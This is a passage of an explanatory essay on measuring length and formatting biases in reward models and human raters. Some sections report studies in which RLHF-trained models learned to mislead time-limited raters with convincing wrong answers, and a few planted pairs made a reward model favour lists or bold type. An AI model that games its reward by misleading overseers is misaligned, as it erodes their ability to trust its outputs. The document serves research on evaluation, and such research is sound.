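If an answer lacks the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. The comparison is then between the two rewrites, so any unintended changes the rewriter tends to make should affect both and cancel out.

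Whether a film review starts with a vowel, for example, should make no difference to its score. A review beginning "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" scored −7.6. The rewriter changed the opening to "Great to see" but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Restoring "It was" left the score at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The two rewrites have the same score, so comparing them gives an estimated effect of zero.

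The researchers tested this on a larger scale by adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. As they misspelled more words, the simple comparison and the single rewrite both gave increasingly negative estimates, while the double rewrite stayed close to zero. They also replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, whose scores should not depend on length, and chose reviews so that the longer ones were more often positive. The simple comparison's estimates tracked this artificial correlation. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, though those from the single rewrite drifted downwards.

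For several leading reward models, the simple comparison showed much larger effects of length than the double rewrite. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of simple comparisons. One reward model whose developers had tried to reduce length bias also improved less than the simple comparison implied, and it may have started to penalize complexity. These results call for caution in measuring bias, but they don't show that style has no effect on reward models' scores. RM-Bench also changes style by rewriting, and its Hard scores show that reward models strongly favor the richer version, although its versions differ in detail and formatting as well as length.

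The mathematical guarantee for the double rewrite rests on two assumptions. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must change the score by the same amount whether or not the attribute is present. Correcting typos meets the first assumption if the rewriter does it every time. Rewrites that change length can easily violate it. A rewriter asked to lengthen A may add the pad checks, then remove them when asked to shorten the result. The checks then appear only in the long version, so the procedure counts their value as an effect of length.

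This test doesn't assume any idea of true preference because it examines only the reward model. It can show that the model scores B 0.41 points higher than A, but fitting the labels would produce that gap whether the feature adds quality or only the look of it. Determining whether B deserves the higher score requires asking people or measuring outcomes.

A related test changes both answers in a pair and checks whether the reward model still ranks them the same way. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) prefer this to comparing an answer's scores before and after a change, because few changes leave quality exactly unchanged. For example, putting quotation marks around one answer preserves its meaning but arguably worsens its style, so a slightly lower score could be fair, but putting them around both answers should not reverse their ranking. In the mathematics items of an existing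 benchmark, correct solutions always gave the final answer in a box and wrong ones always under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced accuracy from above 95% to as low as 73%. The test needs a reliable label for which answer is better, and it cannot show whether the altered feature has any value.

### What people choose when one feature is exaggerated

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with people, using the double rewrite to create pairs of answers meant to differ in one feature. They made 100 pairs each for length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. Flattery needs an opinion to agree with, so the researchers generated questions such as whether modern art is lazy. For vagueness, they used research questions about language technology.

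Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom judged everything except vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves because it required specialist knowledge. Four reward models trained on the same preference data scored the same pairs.

| Exaggerated feature | How often people chose it | How often the reward models chose it |
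|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the reward models | About 61% |
| Structure, such as lists | About as often as the reward models | 89.5% |
| Flattery | About 50% | A little less often than people |

People's and reward models' preferences differed most clearly on length, jargon and vagueness, while both favored structure. But similar totals can hide disagreement about individual pairs. For flattery, the reward models' preferences differed from the majority's in 40.6% of pairs, not much better than the 50% that coin tosses would give. Three language models tested as raters chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time.

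The result for length is less certain than the 33.7% alone suggests. After removing ties and three-way splits, the researchers had 89 pairs, so the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 10 percentage points either way, which still leaves the result below half. The raters also often disagreed with one another. The researchers scored agreement as 1 if all three raters made the same choice and 2/3 if two did, and the average for length was 71.9%, so the raters were unanimous on only about 16% of the pairs. Three raters choosing at random between two responses would be unanimous 25% of the time, though the option to vote for a tie would lower that figure. Since one rater dissented on most pairs, the overall result may hide real differences in taste.

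Jargon shows why a controlled comparison is useful. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, people chose the answer with jargon only 20.9% of the time. Perhaps answers with jargon in ordinary data also contain more expertise, and raters liked the expertise. The questions and raters differed too, and Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that a feature stands out more when little else differs between two answers. If so, the test could exaggerate how much people dislike a feature they would barely notice in normal use.

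This test uses one of several possible standards for true preference, the choice people actually make, averaged over three raters. If raters choose padding, the test cannot distinguish the two worlds, because B beats A 60% of the time in both. It is more informative when they reject padding, as most did here, because raters have little reason to reject words they find useful or impressive. These raters also had to justify each choice in writing, so they may have read more carefully than ordinary raters.

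### Giving raters more time, knowledge or tools

A developer could tell the two worlds apart by repeating the comparison under better conditions, giving randomly chosen raters either one minute or ten and letting the ten-minute group consult a mechanic's notes. In the first world, that group would still prefer B to A 60% of the time and C to A 75% of the time. In the second, careful reading would remove the bonus for looking thorough, so those figures would fall to about 43% and 60%. The hurried raters would have overrated both B and C because of their length, even though C is better than A.

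The standard here is the choice an informed rater would make. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how far a quick judgement can fall short of it. Raters had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was right, using a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a language model's argument. Before the model had any RLHF training, the raters were wrong about 41–43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. But those groups were answering the question itself, while the raters were judging a model's argument, so time was not the only difference.

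A tool that checks only the easy cases can make a rater more confident without making the label more accurate. In the study's programming task, raters had ten minutes and could run the code. One rater was 100% confident that an incorrect program was correct after it passed all four tests the rater had written. The program passed only 26.8% of the tests in the original dataset.

Deciding who counts as better informed is also difficult. A mechanic will spot the dangerous advice in D, but may also dismiss an explanation that a beginner needs. An expert's choice is good evidence of whether the advice is correct, but weaker evidence of whether the answer is easy to follow. One remedy is to give beginners the missing facts and let them choose.

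Asking raters to make a fresh comparison costs more than asking whether they stand by their earlier choices, but it is safer. In a choice-blindness experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's recorded choices to see whether they would notice. With comparisons of unfamiliar text, they missed 91% of the swaps. People who accept a choice they never made may also accept one they made for a bad reason. AI raters are not an easy substitute. When Wu removed the language models' earlier reasoning from their input, the share of swaps they missed rose from almost none to over half.

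Even a fresh comparison assumes that the rater has a preference that better conditions can reveal. If the rater has no real preference between A and B, which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* calls a non-attitude, ten more minutes may produce a more elaborate reason but no better evidence.

### Comparing approval with what happens

The remaining approach is to check whether an answer works. Wen and colleagues did this for two tasks with known answers, the reading questions and programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. They trained policies with RLHF and measured how often the policy was correct and how often people thought it was, both before and after training.

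The reading task used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, the policy was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated how people in a pilot study had checked programs. Raters then judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether each output came from before or after RLHF.

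| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Rater errors | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Raters had not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540). When the researchers rewarded the policy for being correct, correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the gap between approval and correctness.

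However, the rewards may have been more flawed than those in ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. On the reading task, the training program cut each passage so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to find the right answer. The reward models were given no passage. A policy trained this way can still learn to sound convincing, but not to answer correctly. In their rerun with the original settings, the trained policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

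Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switching to a newer language model that could take it as input. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to 50%. When they cut the passage again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy could not improve, and the other changes seem to have stopped the decline.

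The critique reruns only one of the three cases and does not repeat the human study. It reports that training in the programming task cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but it does not test what happens without the cuts. It also acknowledges that optimizing for approval can create an incentive to mislead. The original study is still good evidence that people with only a few minutes will accept more wrong answers when these are well argued, but it is weak evidence about how often standard RLHF produces such answers.

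*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar split between satisfaction and honesty. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but on political questions it also made weasel words about 9.8% more common and empty rhetoric about 6.1% more common. Neither study isolates a surface feature, though. Wen and colleagues found that the more persuasive outputs contained convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments, and that the programs were harder to read, but comparing whole policies cannot show how much any one of these contributed.

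To test a single feature, a developer would have to assign it at random. Half of a group of cyclists could receive A and half C, and the developer would count how many brakes were quiet a week later. The developer would then be measuring quality by correctness or the user's later judgement. Such trials are expensive because they need many participants. If A worked for 70% of cyclists and C for 80%, the developer would need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Simulated outcomes are cheaper, and *RLHS* (2025) uses them to obtain feedback in hindsight, but the results depend on how realistic the simulation is.

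Outcome data also leave out anything that nobody measures. A developer who looked only at the brakes would call the extra words in B spurious, even in the first world, where raters value the reassurance.

### Features that do not change alone

All of these tests work best when two answers differ in only one feature, which is often impossible when the feature is length. Halving C would remove at least one of its checks, so a rater who prefers the original may be responding to its length, to the advice that the shorter version lacks, or to both. Giving the rater more time or measuring outcomes better would not separate these causes, because the answers differ in both ways.

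Lengthening has the same problem. To illustrate their length test, Bharadwaj and colleagues show a 10-word sentence about the benefits of exercise next to a 41-word version. The longer one adds a recommendation of at least 30 minutes a day, replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification through resistance training", and says that people "may" benefit. The rewriter was told to change only the length, but this example also changes the content, jargon and hedging. If the tested pairs were similar, some of the people who rejected the longer answers may have been rejecting the jargon.

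Reber and colleagues point out that changing the instruction changes the attribute being tested. "Make this longer by repeating the main point" and "make this longer by explaining each step" are different treatments, so a result for one may not hold for the other. The researchers also distinguish an attribute's effect on answers that already have it from its effect on answers that don't, and the two can differ. For example, lengthening short answers may mostly add padding, while shortening long ones may mostly remove advice, and averaging the two effects would hide this difference.

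A developer can learn more by varying padding and advice separately. In the brake example, adding B's 30 words of padding to C gives a fourth answer of 80 words. Comparing B with C shows the effect of different advice at the same length, while comparing A with B, and C with the fourth answer, shows the effect of padding when the advice is unchanged. If padding helps A more than it helps C, then extra words are less impressive beside real advice, and no single length deduction would be right for both. Careful raters could compare all four answers, and cyclists could try them. This design measures only the effect of padding, not of length in general.

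The tests differ in what they vary and what they can establish:

| Test | What it varies | What it holds fixed | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double rewrite, scored by a reward model | One attribute of an answer | The prompt, and the rewriter's habits if they are the same in both directions | Whether the model rewards the attribute |
| Same change to both answers | The wording or format of the pair | Which answer is better, according to a trusted record | Whether a superficial change can reverse the model's ranking |
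| Rewritten pairs, judged by people | One feature, as far as the rewriter can isolate it | The prompt and, ideally, the advice | Whether people choose the feature for itself, and whether a reward model agrees |
| More time, knowledge or tools | The conditions under which raters judge | The prompt and both answers | Whether a preference survives a more careful look |
| Outcomes | The answer that each user receives | The task and the measure of success | Whether the answer works better, on that measure |
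| Padding and advice varied separately | Each of the two, alone and together | Advice when padding changes, and length when comparing B with C | How much of a longer answer's advantage comes from its advice |

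## When longer answers are better

In ordinary preference data, a longer answer usually differs from its rival in several ways at once, because the answers weren't written to vary padding and advice separately. Word count combines these differences into a single number.

### What word count adds together

Whether an answer deserves its length depends on three things:

- **Useful content** consists of words that tell the user something correct and relevant. All 20 words of A and all 50 words of C belong here.
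- **Padding** makes up 30 of the 50 words in B.
- **Fit** is how well the length suits the request. It depends on the prompt as well as the answer, so the same text can fit one request and not another.

An answer can be free of padding and still be the wrong length. If the cyclist had asked, "What should I clean a brake rotor with? One line, please," everything in C would still be true, but it would exceed the one-line limit, and even A would be longer than necessary. If the cyclist had asked for a full maintenance checklist, C would be too short.

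New content isn't always useful either. D adds about as much new information as C, but some of it is dangerous.

### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose a related split. They study win rates, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to a reference answer. They define quality as whatever makes the judge prefer an answer, and assume that it has two parts:

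quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

Desirability is the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It depends on properties such as consistency and toxicity but, by definition, not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. The researchers measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly the information in the answer beyond what the prompt already determines.

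To test the split, they gave GPT-4 different instructions for answering the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval, a standard set for comparing assistants. GPT-4 also judged each answer against its own ordinary answer, so a win rate of 50% means no difference. In the first experiment, they kept information mass roughly constant and varied desirability. Pasting the same answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost, as did illogical and biased ones. In the second experiment, they asked for brief or comprehensive answers without restricting desirability. Detailed answers had the highest win rate and concise ones the lowest.

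Twenty-five people who work with language models also judged the answers. In another comparison, the reference answer was in the same length range as the answer being tested.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge | Win rate, people as judges | People, reference of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 16.0% | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2% | 66.7% | 58.9% |

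People ranked the types of answer in the same order as GPT-4. The win rate of detailed answers was 11.6 points above 50% against ordinary answers but only 6.0 points above it against references of similar length, so about half of their advantage seems to have come from being longer. Concise answers still lost when matched by length, but the shortest length band covered everything up to 200 words, so they may still have been much shorter than the references.

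The split is less clean than the formula suggests. When GPT-4 wrote answers to fit five length bands, its win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose from 20.7% for answers averaging 146 words to 71.2% for those averaging 708, then fell to 67.0% at 913 words, although the entropy kept rising. Hu and colleagues explain the fall by saying that excessive length can reduce desirability, which means desirability is not independent of length.

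Information mass also differs from useful content. Entropy can reveal that three copies of an answer contain no more information than one, but not that oil ruins brake pads, so C and D would have a similar information mass. The researchers also define quality by the judge's choice, so their experiments can show what judges reward but not whether the judges are right.

### Where length carries signal

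The human judges' choices are still good evidence that short answers often leave out something readers want. When GPT-4 was asked to be concise, its answers lost 89% of their comparisons, 39 points worse than an even split. When it was asked for detail, its answers did only 12 points better than an even split. We would expect this if its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words, already contained most of what the judges wanted. However, nobody checked whether the judges would have used the extra detail.

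Evidence that longer answers are better would be more convincing if the outcome didn't depend on a judge's impression. *On the peer review reports* (2023) compares the length of 85,093 referees' reports on scientific papers with the papers' later citations. Papers with longer reports tended to collect more citations. The study's explanation is that long reports ask for more improvements, which make the papers better. It's also possible that interesting papers attract both longer reports and more citations, which would make interest a confounder.

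Longer answers may be more accurate on some kinds of questions. In an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, deducting reward for length made a model less accurate on open-ended factual questions but not on multiple-choice ones. The model also became overconfident, so shorter answers may not be the only reason its accuracy fell.

Whether extra words help depends on the request. In one AlpacaEval prompt, the user asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred a long, redundant answer, while people preferred a much shorter one. The user needed a classification, and hundreds of words about context and nuance did little to provide it. For summaries and open-ended questions, however, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) observe in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that people usually rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief and vague one, and that some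 users explicitly ask for detail. They give this as a reason to doubt that true preferences are entirely independent of length, but they do not measure it.

The right length may also depend on who is asking, as the differences between people in PRISM suggested. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) uses preferences that a language model generated for imaginary users. Chosen and rejected answers were similar in length overall, but the chosen answers were longer when the imaginary user was a professor. This is weak evidence about real professors, because the language model may have relied on a stereotype that professors like detail.

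### Where length only looks like signal

In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) tested padding directly by lengthening ten referees' reports from a machine-learning conference without adding substance. They turned section headings into opening sentences, repeated the summary in other sections, wrote out the multiple-choice ratings in words and copied in the paper's abstract. The average length rose from 268 to 755 words.

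The researchers then randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers to see either the original or the padded version of a report. The padded versions scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. Among the individual criteria, padding had the largest effect on coverage, measured by how strongly evaluators agreed that the report dealt with everything it should. Padding raised that rating by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, although it covered nothing new. So even if longer reports are better on average, as the citation data suggest, evaluators also reward length that doesn't improve a report.

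This result seems to conflict with the rewriting test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, in which people usually rejected the longer answer. Those raters saw the short and long versions side by side, so they could easily notice that the longer one added little. The evaluators of the referees' reports saw only one version, which may explain the difference, though the texts and evaluators also differed. Ordinary preference pairs fall in between, because raters see two answers but rarely two versions of the same one.

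Length can also make readers trust an answer more without helping them judge it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to each read 40 answers from a language model to multiple-choice and trivia questions and estimate the probability that each answer was right. The explanations came in three lengths: the long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, the short ones had 24 to 34, and the briefest had about 9 and gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it.

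People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the added length neither helped nor clearly harmed their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.5 if people were guessing. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest ones, and the statistical test favoured no difference by about 4 to 1.

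In this experiment, longer explanations could not make the answers more correct, because the model wrote them after choosing its answers. They could have revealed a mistake to someone with the knowledge to recognize it, but most participants lacked that knowledge. When participants rejected the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers. Real experts might be better. Steyvers and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to longer, open-ended questions.

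*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a smaller study, found a similar result. In it, 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The study compared having an explanation with having none, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length.

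For the brake question, these results suggest that a beginner may trust both C and D more than A because they are longer. The extra 30 words help a reader choose between C and D only if the reader knows something about brakes.

### How much of the gain from preference training was length

If raters and reward models give credit for length, training may raise scores mainly by making answers longer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an early study of RLHF with 7-billion-parameter models, investigated this using three datasets: WebGPT, in which people chose between long answers to questions; Stack, in which upvotes determined the preferred answer to a technical question; and RLCD, a set of conversations with automatically generated labels.

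They first sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much the reward had risen within each band. Improvements within the bands accounted for 2% of the total rise on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from a shift towards longer answers. The share within bands may have been higher on Stack because the answers were already close to the maximum length before training.

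They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|.

The reward is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens, a target the researchers set for each dataset. For comparison, they also generated eight answers with the untrained policy and kept the longest. Language models imitating human raters compared the results with the untrained policy's ordinary answers.

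| Dataset | Win rate, learned reward model | Win rate, length-only reward | Win rate, longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length-only reward reproduced almost all of the improvement. The WebGPT results do not fit the explanation that the simulated raters were just counting words. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length won more often than the longest of eight, although it wrote 118 tokens on average compared with 141. It also came close to the policy with the learned reward model, which wrote 230 tokens.

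Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting away from the starting model explains this result. Repetitive text is improbable under the starting model, so a policy that must write longer answers without drifting far may make them more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, the answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%. Pressure to write more can therefore produce content as well as padding, and the researchers accept that optimizing for length may be legitimate. They are more critical of the learned reward models, which did hardly better than a formula that ignored the meaning of the words.

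Length plays a smaller role in later results. Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of a model before and after DPO, which fits a policy directly to the labels. Training made the answers about 80 words longer. It raised win rates by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 percentage points against fixed reference answers, and by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points against references of similar length, so 68% to 84% of the gain remained once length was matched. These percentages are rough because the training method, models and judge all differ from those in the 2023 study, and the reference answers changed between the two comparisons. Still, they show that preference training can improve answers in ways that length doesn't explain.

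Reward models are still sensitive to length. In the conversation data that Zhao and colleagues used, raters chose the longer answer in 58% of test pairs. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model matched the raters' choice in 80.7% of pairs where the chosen answer was longer, but only 56.9% where it was shorter. To help develop a correction method, the researchers fitted a curve to the model's scores at different lengths. The scores rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly.

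This curve describes a reward model, so it doesn't show that readers stop benefiting after 100 tokens. It also pools answers to different prompts, whose scores are not comparable, so part of its shape may reflect which prompts receive long answers. In AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge, win rates kept rising until about 700 words. The turning point evidently depends on the requests and the judge, so neither figure is a general limit on how long a good answer can be.

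A reward model that uses length can also predict labels better. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models four extra pieces of information about each answer: its length, whether it refused the request, how toxic it was and how closely its meaning matched the prompt. A standard measure of predictive accuracy, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. The result doesn't show how much of the gain came from length, or that the models became better at judging answers.

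### Who pays for the reading

Reading a long answer is a burden for people but not for a language model acting as a judge. That burden is different for a paid rater than for someone who needs the answer.

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used webcams and mouse movements to track how 59 paid online workers read chatbot answers. On average, people paid most attention to the early text. When answers were longer, they spent more of their time on that text and moved through the rest more slowly. Some barely read the answer. Webcams locate gaze only roughly, so these broad patterns are more reliable than the details.

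The researchers recorded the furthest point each person reached and treated it as the answer's effective length. If someone stops after the first 20 words of C, its effective length for them is 20 words, and they don't benefit from the pad checks or spend time on them.

Paying raters a fixed amount can bias labels for or against longer answers, because it gives raters a reason to finish early. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, people received $8 for judging 40 multiple-choice questions, which the researchers equated to about $12 an hour. That allows roughly one minute per question, and anyone who finished in half the time would have earned $24 an hour. A rater on similar terms can skip the extra words in a long answer, which saves reading time but leaves the impression of thoroughness, and this favours B and D. A rater who instead resents the extra words as unpaid work might mark C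 down, even though a cyclist at home would be glad of the checks.

Time spent is also a poor sign of careful judgment. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked factual claims, usually with help from a language model or retrieved text. The correlation between time spent and accuracy was only 0.099.

Users have to spend time reading an answer and then act on it. A cyclist at the roadside may want only the first fix, but at home the same cyclist may gladly read for another minute to avoid a second search. An answer that suits the request can also be quicker to assess. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people spent an average of 80.7 seconds reviewing a chatbot's response, but only 55.0 seconds if they had first answered clarifying questions. The questions may have led to responses that suited the requests better, or helped people decide what to look for. The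 26-second difference excludes the time spent answering the questions, so it doesn't show that people saved time overall.

### When length should count

The reading cost makes it possible to turn the brake example into a rule. Take the earlier points for content and deduct c points for every word, where c is larger for a user in more of a hurry:

value = points for content − c × number of words.

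| Answer | Points for content | Words | Value to a patient user (c = 0.01) | Value to a hurried user (c = 0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 2 | 50 | 1.5 | −2.0 |
| C | 4 | 50 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| D | −2 | 50 | −2.5 | −6.0 |

B has the same content as A but is 30 words longer, so it scores 30c lower. A is therefore better whenever the user's time has any value, unless the user finds B's reassurance worth reading 30 more words. C earns 2 points more than A but loses 30c for its extra length, so it is better when c is below 2/30, or about 0.067 points per word. This is true for the patient user but not for the hurried one. C and D are the same length, so length doesn't help in choosing between them, and C is better by 6 points for every user.

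These figures assume the user needs the pad checks. If cleaning the rotor solves the problem 70% of the time, the checks matter in only 30% of cases, and their expected value falls from 2 points to 0.6. C then beats A only when c is below 0.6/30, or 0.02.

The order of the advice can change this. C begins with the most likely fix, so a cyclist could clean the rotor first and read on only if the noise continues. The expected effort of reading the checks then also falls to 30% of its earlier value, and the threshold returns to 0.067. Because readers may stop early, a safety warning should also come near the beginning.

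More generally, suppose that a longer answer adds several pieces of content and w extra words. Let v be what a piece is worth to a user who needs it, and q the chance that this user does. The longer answer deserves a higher score when

sum of (q × v) over the added pieces > c × w.

Wrong or dangerous content has a negative v. An explanation that a beginner needs to follow the advice has a positive v, even if it adds no new instruction. Meeting a user's request for a particular length also has some value.

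Under the rule, extra words earn no credit in themselves, so a rater has to judge what they add. The rater can do this by imagining the longer answer without them. A user who received B would then lose at most some reassurance, a user who received C would lose two useful checks, and a user who received D would be safer.

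## When lists, headings and other structure help the reader

An answer can keep its words and still change its structure, which here means its division into steps, bullet points, headings and bold type. Answer C could look like this:

Squealing usually means there is dirt or oil on the rotor.

1. Clean it with isopropyl alcohol and a fresh cloth.
2. If the noise persists, check the pads: sand them lightly if they are shiny, and replace them if oil has soaked in.
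3. Also make sure that the caliper is centred.

The cyclist can now see what to do first and, after cleaning the rotor, can find step 2 without rereading the beginning. Omissions are also easier to spot. A mechanic reading the list may notice that it has no step for testing the brakes before riding.

The layout can also influence a rater who has not read the steps. Three numbered steps look like a complete procedure at a glance, and D would look just as complete if its advice to oil the pads were step 2. Raters often skip the later parts of an answer, but they can see its layout without reading it.

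### What headings do for recall, search and comprehension

Psychologists call headings, bold type and other cues "signaling" when they point readers to the important parts of a text or show how it is organized. A meta-analysis by Schneider, Beege, Nebel and Rey pools 103 studies of signaling with 12,201 participants. Clearinghouse Unterricht's *Gestaltung von Lernmaterial* (2018), a German summary for teachers, gives its main results. The effect size g is the difference in average scores with and without signals, in standard deviations. Recall means reproducing the content of the material, and transfer means applying it to a new problem.

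| Comparison | Effect on recall (g) | Effect on transfer (g) |
|---|---|---|
| All signals, in text and pictures | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Headings, bold words and similar aids in text | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| University students | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Secondary-school pupils | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Primary-school pupils | 0.19 (not significant) | 0.21 (not significant) |
| Mathematics | 0.08 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |

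If scores follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.71 means that about 76% of readers with headings or bold type recall more than the average reader without them. The effect disappears in mathematics, perhaps because the material is abstract and little of it is text. The result for primary schools is less clear because it comes from only seven comparisons. Learners also spent longer on material with signals (g = 0.30), so extra study time may explain some of the benefit.

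It is unclear whether beginners benefit most. In *Data for meta-analysis*, Richter, Scheiter and Eitel found that signals linking text to pictures mainly helped people who knew little about the subject. Schneider and colleagues found no such difference across a wider range of signals.

Signals also affect which parts of a text people remember. In two experiments with 139 college students, reported in *Effects of Organizational Signals on Free Recall of Expository Text*, Lorch and Lorch (1996) found that signals consistently had this effect, but often didn't change how much the students recalled. A heading over the wrong part of an answer could therefore do harm. If D had a bold heading for the cleaning advice and none for the pads, a reader might pay less attention to the dangerous step.

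Headings also help readers find information. *Caption it! The impact of headings on learning from texts* (Prinz-Weiß and König, 2023) cites earlier eye-tracking studies in which headings helped readers search for relevant information and reduced their need to look back at the sentences that introduce a topic.

Their own experiment tested comprehension. They gave 51 university students five science texts of about 500 words each, and randomly chose about half the students to see a question as a heading above each paragraph. The headings added no information. For each text, the students answered three questions about details and three that required them to connect ideas. Students with headings answered an average of 1.54 connecting questions correctly, compared with 0.82 for the others (a difference of one standard deviation). They also did better on details, 1.82 against 1.50, but that difference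 was not statistically significant. Both groups took about the same time to read the texts.

Before seeing the questions, the students predicted how many they would get right. On the connecting questions, those without headings overestimated their score by 0.42, while those with headings were about right on average. The two groups made similar predictions, so headings reduced overconfidence mostly by raising comprehension to the level students already expected. By contrast, in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised people's confidence without improving their judgment.

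However, the sample was small, and the headings may have prepared students for the test because they were questions about relations and processes, much like the connecting questions that followed. Prinz-Weiß and König suggest this as a reason the headings helped less with details. A generic heading such as "Overview" or "Key points" doesn't direct readers to particular relations or processes.

These experiments used texts written for study, whereas people often read a chatbot's answer to get something done. Still, researchers can test comprehension of AI-written text on a large scale. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Google researchers randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either original texts or versions simplified by a language model, then asked them multiple-choice questions. That experiment changed the wording, but a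 developer could use the same design to compare an answer in paragraphs with the same answer as a list.

### What raters and reward models do with structure

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined a sample of reward-model training data and found that when only one of two answers was structured, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. The link between structure and people's choices was much stronger in the rewritten pairs, where structure was meant to be the only difference. People therefore seem to choose structure for its own sake, at least for the one-sentence questions in this test, many of which a list can answer well.

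Readers may also give structure credit for qualities it cannot provide. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues found that people perceived answers with lists and headings as slightly more creative as well as more helpful. Bullet points can make an answer easier to use, but they probably don't make it more creative. However, the structured answers may have contained better ideas.

As with length, the choice of language model may be a confounder. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT tended to use headings and put the key point of each list item in bold, while Claude used plainer lists and often no bold type or headings. Bold type could therefore predict the label simply because a better model uses more of it.

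Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how little data it takes to make a reward model favour a format. They took pairs from UltraFeedback, removed every pair in which an answer contained the format, and added a few pairs whose answers differed only in that format, always labelling the formatted answer as the winner. They then tested the trained reward models on 200 more such pairs for each format.

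| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Reward model preferred the version with a list | Reward model preferred the version with bold type |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

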